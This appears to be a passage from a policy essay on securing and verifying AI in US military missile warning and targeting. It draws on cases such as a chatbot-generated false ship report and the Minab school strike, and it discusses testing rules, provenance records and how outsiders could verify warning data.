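*AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, is more specific about data. Its intended readers include defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, but nobody has to follow it. It recommends keeping signed, append-only records and screening data for anomalies before training. It describes filtering malicious data out of the training sets of large general-purpose models as "a best-effort endeavor", because precise methods are impractical to prescribe. The agencies would like suppliers to provide test results showing that their filters work.

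The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding rules for testing AI in weapons and other military systems, and names missile defence as an example. Testers must document the "pedigree" and history of the training data. They must also keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. The test set must include unfamiliar cases and may include erroneous inputs, but it can consist entirely of simulated data. An evaluation "may include" testing the model under adversarial attack, so a programme could apparently comply without doing so.

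The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text and images, because test procedures for it were not mature. If new warning software uses a language model to read intelligence reports, the manual would not cover that model.

Congress added to the Pentagon's duties in the annual defence law of December 2025. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI, including standards for testing and auditing, and required a report on current practices by 31 August 2026. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, and the Pentagon must then write the framework's practices into its rules for contractors. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh these protections against how much they would slow AI development, so the final requirements could be strict or mild.

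The first progress report on Section 1513 was due in mid-June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, pointed out that the deadline had passed. Neither that report nor the one due in August appears to be public, though Congress may have received them in classified form.

Other public evidence has disappeared. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon took down 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its independent weapons-testing office, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports*. The Pentagon said it did so because adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into classified intelligence. This fear is plausible, since AI is good at combining harmless facts. But the same office wrote the manual on testing AI, and outsiders have now lost the easiest way to see the results of the office's tests.

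The House Armed Services Committee has proposed that next year's defence law include a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the programme covered warning systems, it might prevent gaps like NORAD's missing records of garbled messages from before June 1980.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the details, which come from anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined secret intercepts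 with open sources and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source called the report "entirely false". The Pentagon would not discuss the incident but told the Daily Beast that it was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence. CNN's sources said that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before operations.

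*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) uses the case to argue that mixing military data with commercial and open data increases a military's exposure to false data. More data makes a decision-support system more useful, which gives armed forces a reason to add sources they do not control. An adversary without access to a classified archive can still publish false shipping records or synthetic images. The argument that outside sources give adversaries easier access is convincing, but the ship case is weak evidence for it. Nobody has reported that an adversary planted anything, and the chatbot might have made the same mistake using classified data alone.

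The case is stronger evidence for keeping provenance records than for using anomaly detection. Reformatting the chatbot's answer made it look like an ordinary report and hid the step that most needed checking. A record stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo, with links to the intercepts and web pages it used, would have shown every reader what to check. Anomaly detection would probably have added little, because the claim was obviously unusual, which was why commanders acted on it.

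If intelligence still affects how confident NORAD is that an attack is under way, as it did in the Cold War, a false report of this kind could affect missile warning without anyone tampering with a sensor. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that would place intelligence reports beside radar tracks. That software could count the same evidence twice if a report was based on data the software had already received by another route.

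### When true data becomes false with age

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation described its findings anonymously in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Analysts had identified the site years earlier as part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

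The old entry went into Maven, the AI-enabled software that the military uses to prepare and coordinate strikes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven's maker, Palantir, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality. The officials also blamed rushed planning and cuts of about 90 percent to the teams that protect civilians. No one from those teams reviewed the site.

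Responsibility is also disputed at a higher level. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the White House dismissed the UN body behind the inquiry. President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

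Nobody had to tamper with the database entry for it to become false. Its hash would still have matched and its signature been valid. Provenance records could have helped if they had included the date someone last confirmed the site's use and Maven had rejected any target without a recent confirmation. The signing date would be a poor substitute, because an old entry gets a new one whenever someone copies it into another system and signs it again.

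Officers and software interpret missile-warning readings using information that can go out of date, such as catalogues of objects in orbit, lists of launch sites and archives of missile signatures. The readings themselves are only seconds old, so they do not have this problem. A centre could give each entry in these records an expiry date and show officers when an assessment relied on an expired one. Deleting expired entries automatically would be unwise, since an old record of a missile base may still be correct.

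### Does faster software leave more time to check?

Supporters of AI in warning systems argue first from the amount of data. Agahi argues that analysts may be unable to process it quickly enough in a crisis, and Peck describes AI as increasingly indispensable to overworked operators as missiles and drones multiply. The supporters' strongest quantitative evidence is the Space Force study that removed 80 percent of false tracks. Some further support comes from Palantir, which since Minab has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies.

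Critics worry about how people use the software. Agahi points out that a system may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. Before the Iran war, work on target lists that had taken staff several hours came to take minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily.

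Much of this disagreement is about how to use the time that the software saves. If it cuts five minutes of sorting to five seconds, officers could use the saved time to call a radar site, or commanders could demand an answer five minutes sooner. Washington chose the pace of its air campaign against Iran, but in missile warning the missile's flight time sets the limit, so faster processing could add to the few minutes that a president has. The case for AI is therefore stronger in early warning than in targeting, provided that procedures reserve the time gained for checking. The solicitation specifies how fast results must appear, but not what anyone should do before acting on them.

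### Reviewing the whole system

*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, written by Isabelle Williams for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes a broader check, in which every nuclear-armed state would carry out fail-safe reviews with AI in mind. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how a country's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Williams doubts that either assumption still holds.

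Williams also argues that keeping a human in charge is too narrow a goal, because it is unclear what control means when that person relies on an AI's assessment and has no time to question it. A review of the launch decision alone could miss the ship report or an outdated database, since both lie well outside nuclear command, but a wider review could trace the data back to them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends two kinds of test that reviewers might use: simulated attacks on the software and its operators together, and trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Published detector tests rarely include operators, so these trials would supply evidence that is now scarce.

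Both proposals leave the examination to the government that owns the system. Independent reviewers would need access to secrets, and the government would choose whom to admit and what to publish.

### What could an ally, a legislature or an adversary verify?

Secrecy limits what outsiders can check, and the limits differ for each outsider. The table is inferred from how the defences work, because no public agreement describes such checks for warning data.

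| Outsider | What it could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ally that shares data | Signatures, its own copies of the log's roots, and launches that its own sensors also saw | Data that the partner withheld |
| Legislature | Whether required tests and reports exist, and their contents if it has cleared staff | Anything the executive refuses to hand over |
| Adversary | Whether announced launches match what its own satellites saw | Nearly everything inside the system |

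An ally is in the best position because it can check signatures and log proofs for itself instead of taking its partner's word.

A legislature has legal powers instead, and Hart and Goldwater's inquiry in 1980 shows how much those can achieve. They achieved far less after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported the demand in July, but the findings were still unpublished in late November, nine months after the strike. If a legislature has to wait that long for an account of one strike, it would probably struggle to check a secret warning model.

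A sealed test set could give legislators or allies firmer evidence without making the data public:

1. Before the contractor delivers the model, testers hash the test set together with a secret random number and give the result to the outsider.
2. The contractor does the same with the finished model.
3. Testers run the model on the test set and record its score.
4. An auditor with the right clearance later opens both, checks the hashes and repeats the test.

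The random number stops anyone from confirming a guess about the contents by hashing it. If the hashes match, nobody swapped the test or the model afterwards. The outsider still has to trust the auditor to judge whether the test was hard enough.

Real launches are also too scarce for a very demanding test. If a model misses none of *n* independent launches, testers can rule out miss rates above about 3/*n* at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With a year's 65 or so real events, they could therefore rule out only miss rates above roughly 4.5 percent. Ruling out anything above 1 percent would take about 300 launches, or more than four and a half years' worth. Also, once testers tell a contractor which launches the model missed, the next version can be fitted to those launches, so a perfect score on the same set means much less. Under the Pentagon's manual, the independent test set is expected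 to grow over time, which would help.

Independent red teams, which attack the system as an adversary would, can look for failures that no archive contains. They need enough access to tailor their attacks to the model, because standard attacks are too weak a test. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of safety, since a foreign intelligence service may have more time and money. The military would find it harder to ignore a team that reported directly to a legislative committee, but more people would then have a list of the system's weaknesses.

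Adversaries can verify the least, because proof of how a detector works would also help them defeat it. Nuclear-armed states mostly offer one another promises. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The first statement covers the information that leaders receive as well as the final order, but neither statement includes a way to check compliance or a method for verifying warning data.

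Exchanging facts about launches is more useful than exchanging promises about software. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The recipient can compare each notice with its own satellite and radar data without revealing how its sensors or models work. An announced launch therefore also tests the recipient's system against a label from outside its own archive. However, the sender could stage an unrepresentative flight, and a notice helps during the launch only if it reaches the crews monitoring the screens, which apparently did not happen in Russia in 1995.
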